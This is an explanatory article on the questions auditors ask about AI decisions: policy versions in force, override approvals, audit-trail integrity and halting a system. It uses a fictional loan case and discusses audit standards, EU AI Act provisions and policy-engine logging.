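# Questions auditors ask about AI decisions: the policy in force, override approvals, the audit trail and the ability to stop the system

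## What do auditors ask about an AI decision, and what counts as an answer?

In an audit of an AI decision, someone who took no part in the decision examines whether the AI system followed its operator's rules and whether the operator can prove it. The decision may be a refused loan, an insurance claim paid without human review, or an email that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks through other software) sent on a firm's behalf. Auditors have long examined the decisions of clerks and ordinary programs in the same way, by taking a claim the organisation makes about itself and looking for evidence for and against it. The rules are harder to establish with AI systems because they can be in a prompt, a numerical threshold or a model that a supplier updates. Any of these may change without visible notice, and the system can make thousands of decisions between changes.

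Four questions keep coming up:

1. Which policy was in force when the system made the decision?
2. Who approved any override, and why?
3. Is the record still intact and complete, months later?
4. Can a human stop the system?

"Policy" here means the rules that govern what an AI system may decide or do, as people wrote them and as software enforces them. The version in force is the exact text, thresholds, prompt, model and settings that applied when the system made a particular decision. An override is a human act that reverses an AI output or permits something the policy would block. The audit trail is the time-ordered record of decisions, approvals and changes. It has integrity if nobody has changed or removed an entry since it was recorded, and it is complete if it holds every event it should. A log can have either property without the other. Auditors also want a demonstration, not just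 a description in a manual, that an authorised person can stop the system and leave it in a safe state.

### A declined loan

In this fictional case, a lender lets an AI system decide loan applications. Version 12 of its credit policy requires a minimum score of 600. On 2 March 2026 the lender approves version 13, which raises the minimum to 620 from 14:00 on 4 March. At 14:07 that day the system declines an applicant who scored 610. At 15:30 a loan officer overrides the decline. On 10 September an auditor asks about the case.

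The same applicant would have met the minimum eight minutes earlier, so the answer to the first question depends on whether the software switched at 14:00. An approval dated 2 March does not prove that it did. The override gave the applicant the result they would have had under version 12, but that outcome doesn't show whether the officer had a good reason or just disliked the new rule. By September, 190 days have passed, long enough for someone to have edited or deleted the entries. If the 620 had been a typing error for 602, someone would have needed the authority and the means to halt the system that afternoon, before it turned away many more people.

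### Who asks

An organisation's internal audit unit is usually the first to ask about an AI decision. It checks governance, risk management and controls, and reports directly to the board, which gives it some independence from the managers it examines. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe internal audit as standard at listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. They argue for it at the laboratories that develop the most capable models, where they found little evidence that outside checks went beyond particular technical claims to cover how the whole company is run.

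External auditors, the firms that examine a company's accounts, become interested in AI when it affects financial reporting. PwC, one such firm, warns companies in its *Responsible AI* series that auditors may ask whether staff followed a requirement as well as whether it exists. The evidence PwC suggests keeping ready includes approval workflows, exception logs and documentation of override decisions.

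Regulators have begun to standardise their requests. Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*, a law firm's note, describes a pilot by US state insurance regulators, scheduled for March to September 2026. The regulators use four exhibits to ask an insurer how much AI it uses, how it governs that use, what its high-risk systems are and what data they run on. Customers ask similar questions before they buy. Gomez and colleagues note that the laboratories publish security certifications for them on "trust centre" web pages. Such a certificate would not show which threshold a system applied at a particular time.

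### Inquiry, observation, inspection, re-performance

The terms for judging an answer come from financial auditing. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of listed companies. Its standard on auditing internal control, *AS 2201*, ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and re-performance. The standard covers financial reporting and was not written specifically for credit decisions, but the four tests can be applied to them with little change.

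In an inquiry, the auditor asks the lender's credit manager which minimum applied on the afternoon of 4 March, and the manager says it was 620, after a change that day. Observation means watching a person or system perform the procedure. The auditor could sit beside an operator on 10 September and see the system decline a test applicant with 610, but that would not show which minimum applied in March. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a companion standard on audit evidence, describes another weakness of observation, which is that people may behave differently because an auditor is watching.

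For the March decision, the auditor therefore needs to inspect the log entry for 14:07, the approval of version 13 and any record of the new threshold going live. Re-performance goes further, because the auditor runs the check independently, using the applicant's data and the version 13 settings, and compares the results. This is easy with a fixed threshold, since 610 is always below 620. It is harder with generative AI, because the same prompt can produce different text on different runs, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that anything went wrong. The auditor can still re-perform the predictable steps around the model, such as the approval step or the rule that sends doubtful cases to a person.

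In both standards, the PCAOB holds that inquiry alone cannot support a conclusion that a control is effective. Even an honest manager, asked six months later, may recall the announcement of a change rather than the change itself, and any manager has an interest in the answer. The PCAOB generally considers evidence more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, when the auditor obtains it directly, and when it is an original rather than a copy. A log the auditor exports personally is therefore better evidence than a screenshot received by email. The auditor must still test whether company-produced information is accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to keep it so.

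Inquiry is still useful for deciding where to look. The PCAOB lets auditors rely on it alone only when they have already tested a control earlier in the year and the risk that the control has since stopped working is low.

Some of the best-known outside reviews of AI laboratories rely on evidence that ranks low on this scale. When the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in 2025, Anthropic supplied written responses, interviews and answers to a structured checklist, according to Gomez and colleagues. Much of this material is close to the inquiry end of the scale, and METR mostly did not inspect the sensitive evidence behind it. METR was open about these limits, rating where the support was strong and where it was limited. The strongest tests need the access that laboratories are most reluctant to give, because model weights and internal logs are dangerous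 to share.

### Design and operation

A control is a step that prevents or catches errors, such as a rule that two people must approve any change to a credit threshold. Auditors ask separately whether a control is well designed and whether it operates effectively. It is well designed if it would do its job when competent people with the right authority carry it out as prescribed. It operates effectively if people actually carried it out that way and had that authority and competence.

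COSO, a joint initiative of five accounting and auditing bodies, applies its internal control framework to AI in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026). The guidance includes a good example of control design, in which an AI agent matches transactions and posts them to the ledger by itself only when its confidence in the match exceeds a validated threshold. Any change to the threshold requires approval by several people, logged evidence, and a later sample check to confirm accuracy. An auditor can quickly read this and find the design sound, but only records from the time can show whether anyone did the sample check after the last change.

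A company's practices can differ widely from its documented controls. Gomez and colleagues cite the audits of Boeing's 737 MAX, where staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures, and the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies but left known vulnerabilities unpatched. They argue that without interviews, walkthroughs and incident records, an audit can confirm only that controls exist and suit their purpose on paper.

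In an alert to US auditors, the Center for Audit Quality (2019) warned that checking that someone signed off on a review gives little or no evidence by itself that the review worked. The auditor has to look at the steps the reviewer took and the conclusions they reached.

Testing a control over a longer period gives more evidence than testing it over a shorter one, and the PCAOB asks auditors to balance this against testing close to the date on which they report. If a system's settings change often, passing a test on one day is weak evidence that the control works consistently. For example, if the lender changed its threshold five times in a year and the auditor looked only at the March change, the auditor has learned how the approval rule operated only once.

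### What sixty clean decisions prove

Auditors often test a sample because nobody can read every file. Suppose the lender's officers made several thousand overrides in a year, and the auditor draws 60 of them at random to check that each has a recorded reason and an authorised approver. Even if all 60 pass, the control could still have failed for some of the overrides outside the sample.

If 60 randomly chosen overrides all have proper approval, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that no more than about 5% of all overrides lack it. If a fraction *p* of all overrides lack proper approval, the chance that all 60 picks look fine is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. With *p* at 5%, that chance is about 4.6%. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the limit, 4.9%. Among 4,000 overrides, nearly 200 could therefore still lack proper approval. A single exception in the 60 would raise the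 limit to about 7.7%, and lowering it to 1% would take 299 picks with no exceptions.

These numbers are ordinary in the profession. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed the national offices of six large audit firms and found that teams typically plan for zero exceptions when they set the sample size for a control test. The firms' stated inputs implied samples from 22 items (90% confidence, a tolerable exception rate of 10%) to 59 (95% confidence, 5%). An auditor who tests 60 decisions is at the strict end of what the firms reported.

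The calculation also depends on every override having had a chance of selection, as the Australian standard-setter AUASB requires of audit samples. Overrides that were never logged could not be selected, so finding no problems in a sample of 60 from an incomplete log supports a conclusion only about the overrides in that log.

Some tests need no sampling. The PCAOB's evidence standard lets auditors examine a whole population where they can automate the procedure, and comparing a score with a threshold is very easy to automate. A short script could check every decision the lender's system made in March. Judging whether an officer's stated reason for an override makes sense still requires a person to read a sample. Christensen and colleagues found the same division in general practice, with sampling common for manual controls and less so for automated ones. The lighter testing of automated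 controls assumes that software does the same thing each time, which is true of a threshold check but not of a generative model.

The auditor chose the 14:07 decline because it looks odd, so examining it is not sampling either. The PCAOB does not allow auditors to project the results of hand-picked items to the rest of the population, so even a perfect answer about this applicant would not support conclusions about the others.

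### When a claim can be checked

"Our AI follows our credit policy" is the sort of sentence that turns up in procurement answers and system documentation. An auditor cannot test it as it stands. It names no version, no dates and no records. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the required records, obtainable from named writers, and the decision rule. All four must be fixed before anyone reaches a verdict. The lender's sentence might come out like this:

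| Element | The lender's claim, rewritten |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Credit policy version 13, minimum score 620 |
| Actions and period | Every loan decision the AI system made from 14:00 on 4 March to the end of 31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | The decision log, which the AI system writes; the list of applications received, which a separate intake system writes |
| Decision rule | One approval by the system below 620 contradicts the claim; support requires a logged, conforming decision for every application the system handled |

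The rewritten claim is narrower than the original. It leaves out the officer's override at 15:30, which was a human act and needs its own claim. Operators may find this disappointing, but they lose only what they could not have shown anyway. The definition includes the writers because trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. If the AI system kept both lists, a decision missing from one could also be missing from the other.

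Zhao then allows three verdicts on a claim that every action in scope met the policy. The claim is contradicted when the records establish one authentic violation. It is supported when there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions met the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. When the violation is that something is missing, such as an approval, the auditor can call the claim contradicted only if the record that should contain it is complete for the period.

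So one bad decision can disprove the claim, while thousands of good ones leave it unsupported if there is a gap in the evidence. This asymmetry is milder in audits of financial controls. The PCAOB notes that showing a control to be ineffective generally takes less evidence than showing it to be effective. It also accepts that a control can deviate occasionally and still count as effective, whereas a claim containing the word "every" allows no exceptions. The 60 clean overrides may therefore satisfy an auditor who can tolerate a 5% exception rate, but they cannot support the claim that an authorised person approved every override.

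The AUASB and Zhao disagree more sharply about missing records. Under the AUASB rule, an auditor who cannot test a sampled item, and has no suitable alternative procedure, must count it as a deviation from the control. Zhao would call the same item undecidable, because an approval missing from the surviving record may still have happened. Each rule seems right for its purpose. The AUASB rule is for an auditor deciding whether to rely on a control, and for that decision a lost file is as bad as a failed one. Zhao's rule is meant to prevent accusing a loan officer of something nobody can show. The auditor still reports the lost log as a separate record-keeping finding.

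The definition adapts the conditions that ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard, sets for accepting an engagement: suitable criteria and obtainable evidence. Zhao does not address materiality (how large an error must be to matter), sampling or the auditor's independence, all of which a professional engagement would have to address. Zhao also has not tested the method on real systems. For now, the method is useful mostly because it requires writing the claim down first.

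### Why a saved prompt and answer fall short

In 2026 ISACA, a professional association for information-systems auditors, published a list of what an AI audit trail should be able to show. It has four items:

- who or what initiated the request;
- which data the system retrieved, referenced, filtered or was refused, and whether that use was authorised for the user, task or context;
- which policies, safeguards and access controls were in force at the time;
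- which model, configuration and snapshot of the data were active when the system produced the answer.

ISACA calls the last item "temporal integrity", which is different from having a log that nobody has altered. The list comes from an opinion article and rests on argument rather than a survey or experiment. The argument is still a good one, because many teams mistake a saved transcript of prompts and answers for an audit trail.

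In ISACA's example, an internal assistant correctly answers a question about executive pay for an employee who had no right to the data. The transcript shows a question, an accurate answer and a time, but no sign of the authorisation failure. An auditor cannot tell from it what the system retrieved, whether the employee was entitled to it, whether a policy check ran, whether a safeguard blocked, filtered or allowed the response, or whether anything was bypassed.

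The lender's equivalent of a transcript is a line reading "score 610, declined, 14:07". That line could come from a system that switched to version 13 on schedule or from one still running version 12 that declined the applicant because of a fault. To tell which, the auditor needs the threshold the software applied, the identifier of the policy version, and a record of when that version went live, none of which can be inferred from the outcome. For the override at 15:30, the auditor needs the officer's identity, authority and reason. ISACA's list does not mention override reasons or whether anyone could have stopped the system.

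COSO warns against documentation so extensive that it undermines the efficiency the AI was meant to bring. The evidence it expects depends on how much the company relies on the AI. If a manager approves an AI system's matching of journal entries using only the AI's own output, COSO expects the company to document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose samples and resolved exceptions, and retain enough evidence to support the control. If an employee redoes the matching on all or a sample of the items and documents the review, the expectations may be proportionately lower. COSO wrote this for financial reporting, but by the same reasoning, a lender that lets its system decline applicants unchecked would need more evidence than one whose officers rework a share of the declines by hand.

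## Which laws and standards require these answers?

In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 requires many organisations to create and keep some of the evidence needed to answer the four questions. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes software that assesses individuals' creditworthiness, so they would cover the lender's system. These duties start on 2 December 2027 at the earliest. A lender could meet them and still be unable to show an auditor which credit policy the software applied at 14:07.

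The Act divides the duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system. A lender that buys scoring software is a deployer, but a lender that builds and uses its own is both a provider and a deployer.

### The AI Act, provision by provision

The European Commission's AI Act Explorer gives the current wording of *Article 12*, *Article 14* and *Article 26*, and the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces *Article 19*. They match the auditor's questions as follows:

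| Provision | Who must act | Requirement | Question it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12(1) and (2) | Provider | The system can automatically record relevant events throughout its life | Policy in force (partly); the record |
| Article 14(4)(d) | Provider | The people overseeing the system can disregard, override or reverse its output | Overrides |
| Article 14(4)(e) | Provider | They can interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | Stopping |
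| Article 14(5) | Provider and deployer | Two competent people separately confirm certain biometric matches before the deployer acts on them | Who approved |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | The record |
| Article 26(2) | Deployer | Give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it | Overrides; stopping |
| Article 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system, and suspend its use on finding reason to think it may present a risk | Stopping |
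| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | The record |

None of these provisions lists the policy version as something to log. Article 12 defines the events to log by their purpose, which is to help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after the system is on the market, and let deployers monitor its operation. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act) and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If the provider designed the software to let lenders set their own minimum score, a rise from 600 to 620 is probably not a substantial modification, so the provider could argue that Article 12 doesn't require the log to show it.

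Article 12(3) lists specific log fields for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes matching the faces of passers-by against a watchlist. The logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The last field supports the two-person check in Article 14(5) and is the only one in these provisions that identifies the people behind a decision. The two-person check does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

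Article 12 also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A log of errors, outages and accuracy figures might serve the purposes in Article 12 but contain no individual scores, so it couldn't be used to test the lender's claim about version 13. The lender would have to choose the right records itself and start keeping them in advance.

Under Article 14(4)(d), the loan officer must be able to override the decline at 15:30, but the provision doesn't require anyone to record who did so or why. Article 26(2) requires the lender to assign oversight to someone with the necessary authority, and an auditor can ask for proof of that assignment. Any duty to record the reason for an override would have to come from the lender's own policy or from another law.

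The six-month minimum is short for audit purposes. Counted from the decision on 4 March, it would end on 4 September, and the auditor arrived on 10 September. The Act also requires a retention period appropriate to the system's purpose, so a lender that expects yearly audits would struggle to justify deleting logs after six months. But the minimum does not apply where other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions covered by EU rules on internal governance keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires, so for them the retention period probably depends on that law.

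Both retention duties cover only logs under the firm's control. If the provider hosts the software, the lender may hold very few logs, so the contract needs to specify who keeps which log and how an auditor can get it. Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) do not mention protecting logs against alteration. A firm could therefore keep a log for the full six months and still be unable to show that nobody had edited it.

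The three provisions on stopping a system fit together fairly well. The provider supplies a means of halting the system, and the deployer must appoint someone with the authority to oversee it and must suspend its use when a risk appears. None of these provisions requires the deployer to rehearse a halt or keep evidence of one. Financial institutions again have a separate rule, under which complying with their internal governance rules fulfils the duty to monitor. That rule covers only monitoring, so they still appear to have a duty to suspend a risky system.

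### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties would originally have started on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as credit assessment. Less than a month before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing the creditworthiness of individuals;
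- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

The stated reasons for the delay are that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

The regulation affects who will have to follow Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26, but does not amend their wording. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where product-safety law already gives equivalent protection. It can then limit many of the Act's requirements for those Annex I products, including Articles 12, 14 and 19 but not Article 26. The European Union also moved machinery out of the main high-risk regime. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Neither change affects the lender, whose use comes under Annex III.

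If a high-risk system is already on the market or in use before the December 2027 start date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) A lender whose system was running in March 2026 might therefore never owe an auditor these answers under the Act, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The regulation contains no test for what counts as significant. Raising a threshold probably doesn't count, but replacing the model might. To rely on this exemption, the lender would need to show how the design had changed since the start date, which takes a version history that Article 12 does not explicitly require.

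Where the same company develops both a general-purpose model and the AI system built on it, the EU's AI Office will become the only authority supervising that system, with exceptions that include some systems from financial institutions. The office can order the company to explain the system and to keep any data and documents the office considers necessary for assessing compliance. The company could therefore have to keep records well past six months.

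### What already binds a firm in December 2026

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies alongside the AI Act and doesn't depend on the new dates. Under the GDPR, a firm that decides how to use personal data must be able to show that it complies. When a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects, the person affected can usually obtain human intervention and contest the result. Courts have already examined whether such human involvement was genuine. A 2023 consumer credit directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, adds a right to have an automated credit assessment explained and the decision reviewed.

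Some industry rules go further than the AI Act. In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons when they decline an applicant and to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months, about four times the AI Act's minimum, though these records may not include logs of what the software did. Supervisors' guidance to banks covers overrides of model outputs. EU trading firms that use algorithms must be able to cancel all their open orders immediately.

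So an auditor who examined the declined loan in December 2026 could not report a breach of Articles 12, 14, 19 or 26, even if the lender had kept no logs. The auditor could still report a breach of the GDPR, credit law or the lender's own policy, and should specify which.

### Published standards

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory, but under the AI Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the published standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. When a vendor cites a European AI standard, the auditor should check that it has been both published and listed.

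EN 18286, the first standard written to support the Act, came out in July 2026. CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies responsible for it, describe it in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) as a quality management standard for organisations that provide AI systems. It would help an auditor assess the company that sold the lender its software, but not the lender, unless the lender is also a provider.

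ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies to organisations that use or supply AI. It sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and processes an organisation uses to run its AI work. Certification bodies can certify an organisation against the standard, which is now also a European standard. SIST's *Information technology* (2026), a listing from Slovenia's standards institute, dates the national edition to May 2026. A certificate is useful evidence that the lender has a process for approving changes to its credit policy, but it is not evidence that the software switched to version 13 on time.

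### Drafts on logging and oversight

The standards that deal most directly with the audit trail were unfinished in 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 is the international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is its European counterpart ("pr" marks a draft). In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that the international text had reached its final draft, while the European one had only reached enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment. According to Smith, the international standard provides the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the Act's requirements. DIN, the German standards body, gives the international standard a 2026 date on its *Artificial intelligence* project page and lists the European adoption of that standard as a final draft.

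CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the version of the international standard that went to a vote in November 2025, gives a "user override event" as an example of a log entry and lists human oversight as one of three kinds of trigger for logging. The system's documentation has to justify how accurate its timestamps are, which matters a lot when only seven minutes separate a policy change from a decision. The documentation also has to specify what happens if the log runs out of memory. The standard mentions checking the log for tampering only among the things logging "can include", and in a standard "can" expresses a possibility, not a requirement.

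VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrotechnical association, lists what the logs must capture under that draft. The list mostly covers errors and how the system handled them, plus timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. It does not include the policy version or the reason for an override. The drafters acknowledge in their introduction that nobody can fully know what is important to log until a system is running, so they let each organisation choose which events to log based on its own risk assessment. That is reasonable for a standard meant to cover every kind of AI system, but two lenders could both follow it and keep quite different records.

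CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, dated May 2026, comes closer to addressing which policy was in force. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system was operating "in conformity with the version placed on the market", which refers to the provider's product. Versions 12 and 13 of the lender's credit policy could both run on the same product version, so a log that met this definition might not show which policy applied.

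The same draft takes its definition of integrity, "accuracy and completeness", from an information security standard. An auditor who reads that a log has integrity in this sense still needs to ask separately about altered entries and missing ones. CEN goes beyond the Act's minimum retention requirement for systems that could cause irreversible harm. Their providers would have to arrange for logs to last until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause.

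These gaps could remain in the first published edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announces a temporary procedure for AI standards that skips the formal vote after a positive enquiry and leaves comments for the next version. If CEN and CENELEC use it for the logging standard, an objection that the draft has no field for the deployer's policy would have to wait for the second edition.

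A separate draft, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight. According to DIN (2026), its public enquiry in Germany ran until 7 October 2026. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and on moving the system to a safe state. Other clauses cover testing for automation bias (the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output) and systems where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

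The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has its own draft, AI 300-1. NIST's AI guidance is voluntary, so even the finished document would bind a firm only if a contract or another rule adopted it.

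## Which version of the policy was in force when the decision was made?

If a lender's system declined an applicant at 14:07, the lender can reliably establish which version of the policy was in force only if the software recorded at that moment which rules it was using. A calendar of approved policies can give the wrong answer, because servers load a new policy at different times and parts of the policy can change without anyone approving a new version.

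### What the policy consists of

A lender's system depends on more than the document called "Credit policy version 13". Suppose a language model reads each applicant's payslips and extracts an income figure, the system uses that figure to calculate a credit score, and a fixed rule compares the score with the minimum. The policy then has at least seven parts. To identify most of them exactly, the lender needs a hash of each one, which is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file's contents and that changes if even one character of the file changes.

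| Part | In the lender's system | What identifies the exact version |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | The document the credit committee approved on 2 March | Version number and hash of the file |
| Machine-readable rules | The code that compares the score with the minimum | Revision label and hash |
| Thresholds | The figure 620, in a data file | Hash of the data file |
| System prompt | The standing instructions to the model that reads payslips | Hash of the full text sent to the model |
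| Model version | The supplier's model, with its settings | Fixed model identifier and a copy of the settings |
| Tool definitions | Descriptions of software the model may use, such as a currency converter | Hash of the definitions sent with the request |
| Retrieved documents | Guidance on overtime pay that the model looks up | Document identifier and hash of the passages |

A change to any of these can change a decision. If someone edited the prompt so that the model counted overtime as regular income, an applicant's score might rise from 610 to 625, which would turn a decline into an approval even though the policy was still at version 13. The committee's version number covers only the written policy, the rules and the threshold, so an auditor has to ask about the other four separately.

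Retrieved documents belong to the data snapshot on ISACA's list, although they are easy to overlook because they look like reference material. The lender therefore needs to keep the overtime guidance that the model retrieved in March, or at least a hash of it and an archive containing the matching text.

Published log formats can also leave out information. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) gives a sample log entry for an AI agent that manages software releases. The entry has separate fields for the agent version, the model and the policy version, but none for the prompt. An auditor would have to find out whether the agent version changed every time the prompt did.

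### Approval, publication, deployment and effect

Suppose version 13 of a lender's policy was approved on 2 March. Staff could read it on the intranet from 3 March, and engineers put the new rules on a distribution server at 14:00 on 4 March. The rules took effect on each of the lender's three servers when that server loaded them.

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source policy engine, a program that checks requests against written rules. It can act as a policy decision point, the service that checks a proposed action against the policy and decides whether to allow it, deny it or ask a human. *Bundles*, part of OPA's documentation, explains that each OPA server regularly requests the latest bundle, a package of rules and data such as thresholds, from a central server. In the documentation's example, an OPA server waits 10 to 20 seconds between requests. It enforces the new rules as soon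 as it has loaded a new bundle. The documentation calls this arrangement "eventually consistent", meaning that all the servers end up with the same policy, but not at the same instant.

A server can also fall much further behind. If it cannot reach the central server, it keeps using the rules it has. If it restarts while cut off, it can load the last bundle it activated from its own disk. If the lender requires signed bundles and a new one fails the signature check, OPA keeps the old bundle and reports the failure. This is sensible because the server would otherwise stop making decisions whenever the network had a problem, but it can leave the server on an old policy that nobody chose to keep.

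Suppose server C loses contact with the distribution server shortly before 14:00 and reconnects at 14:20. At 14:09 it approves an applicant who scored 610, two minutes after server A declined someone with the same score. Server C applied version 12 correctly, and the fault was in the rollout. An auditor relying on the policy calendar would instead conclude that the system had ignored its minimum score or that someone had interfered. The lender's claim that every decision from 14:00 followed version 13 is still false. The lender needs to fix how its servers receive policies, and questioning loan officers or replacing the model would not help.

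The lender could have prevented the error by giving version 12 an end time. Any server still using it at 14:00 would then have stopped deciding applications and passed them to staff. The drawback is that a 20-minute network fault would leave 20 minutes of applications queued for staff. A lender might accept that when a change in the law forces a new rule, but could reasonably decide against it when a minimum score rises by 20 points.

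The written policy also has to state which date counts for applications already in progress. If someone applied on 1 March and the policy changed before the system decided on 4 March, either version could be the right one, and an auditor can't tell from the logs which should apply.

### A version stamp in every decision

The surest way to know which rules the software used is to have it write the policy version into each decision as it makes it. OPA can do this. According to Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*, an entry includes a unique decision identifier, the input, the result, the time, labels that identify the OPA server, and the revision of the bundle "at the time of evaluation". The lender's two entries might include:

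| Field | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:07 | 14:09 |
| Server | A | C |
| Bundle revision | credit-13 | credit-12 |
| Score in the input | 610 | 610 |
| Result | Decline | Approve |

Because of the stamp, the answer doesn't depend on accurate clocks. Otherwise, the auditor would have to compare the time of the decision with the time the policy changed, and a clock that was eight minutes wrong could reverse their order.

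OPA can also send reports about itself, which, according to Open Policy Agent's *Status*, include the active revision and the times of the last request for a bundle, the last successful request, the last download and the last activation. If server C could still reach the reporting service at 14:10, its report would show a recent request but no successful one since before 14:00, which points to a connection fault. A download more recent than the last activation would suggest that the bundle had arrived but failed to load. With these reports and the decision log, the auditor can establish that server C ran version 12 until 14:20 and list every decision stamped "credit-12" after 14:00. Only applicants who scored between 600 and 619 could have received a different result under version 13.

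The stamp reliably identifies a policy only if each version has a different label. OPA's revision is free text chosen by whoever builds the bundle, and the file that contains it is optional. If an engineer corrected a typing error and forgot to change the label, two different bundles could both be labelled "credit-13". The example in the documentation uses the identifier of a commit in Git, a version-control system, which is safer because Git computes the identifier from the content. Signed bundles also list a hash for every file.

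The bundle revision also doesn't cover anything that reaches OPA by another route. A threshold loaded through OPA's separate data interface would have no bundle revision in the log. If the lending application sent the threshold with each request, it would appear in the logged input instead. An auditor should therefore ask where the 620 threshold is stored.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a research prototype that ties the version label more closely to the policy text. Each policy has an identifier, a version and a hash of its source text. The program evaluates the same text that it hashed, so other software cannot attach the label "version 13" to different rules, though anyone able to replace the program itself still could. The prototype also accepts the time and the identities of the model and user from the calling software without checking them. Beshane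 tested it on only one simple text-matching policy.

A decision point can also check for a mismatch before it answers. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes one that handles requests from AI agents. It first confirms that its policy version matches the policy engine's. It then evaluates the policy in two separate programs and gives no decision unless they agree on the result of every rule. This should catch an update that reached only half of a server's software, but it would not have helped with server C if both halves still had version 12.

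### When a rule applied and when the lender recorded it

The lender's policy history is also wrong about server C. On 4 March it lists version 13 as in force on all three servers from 14:00, and an engineer discovers the mistake the next morning. If the engineer overwrites the entry, the history becomes accurate but no longer shows what the lender believed that day.

A two-time record solves this by storing both when a rule applied and when the organisation recorded that it did. Database designers call such records bitemporal. Nobody overwrites an entry, and a correction is simply a new one:

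| Recorded | Server | Version | Applied from | Applied until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 16:30 | A, B and C | 13 | 4 March, 14:00 | No end date |
| 5 March, 09:10 | C | 12 | Before 4 March | 4 March, 14:20 |
| 5 March, 09:10 | C | 13 | 4 March, 14:20 | No end date |

The lender's current records show that server C was using version 12 at 14:09, but the records as they stood on the evening of 4 March showed version 13. The earlier records matter when the auditor judges people's conduct, because an officer who reviewed the 14:09 approval that evening had good reason to think the system had malfunctioned and might have reported the wrong fault in good faith.

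The recorded time also makes backdating visible. If someone wrote on 9 September, the day before the audit, that version 13 had applied everywhere since March, the entry would have a recorded time of 9 September. This works only if the system sets the recorded time and staff cannot edit it.

*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) separates times in a similar way. Its sample record of a human approval names the policy and its version, gives the time the organisation's own system assigned to the event, and refers separately to a later timestamp from an outside service. The outside timestamp is evidence that the record existed by then, but not of when the approval took place. In the lender's policy history, such a timestamp would rule out an entry that someone invented months later. The model is conceptual, and Brömme has not tested it on a working system.

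### Model names that change their meaning

If the lender rents its language model from a supplier, the model name in its settings may be an alias, which the supplier can later point to a different model. Google Cloud's *Model versions* lists aliases that switch automatically to each new stable model. Anthropic wrote in the September 2025 edition of its *Models overview* that its aliases typically moved to a new version within a week of release, and it advised customers to use specific versions in production.

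The rules for reading these names also change. From the 4.6 generation of its models onwards, Anthropic treats a name without a date, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, as one fixed version, although short names for older models can still be aliases. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the model an alias refers to still changes over time. Anthropic has documented a period when the alias "fable" meant Fable 5.1 in most sessions but Fable 5 in sessions that ran through a company gateway. An auditor who finds only an alias in the log would need to know the date, the product and the route the request took to identify the model. The auditor's job is much easier if the lender logs the full identifier of the model that answered.

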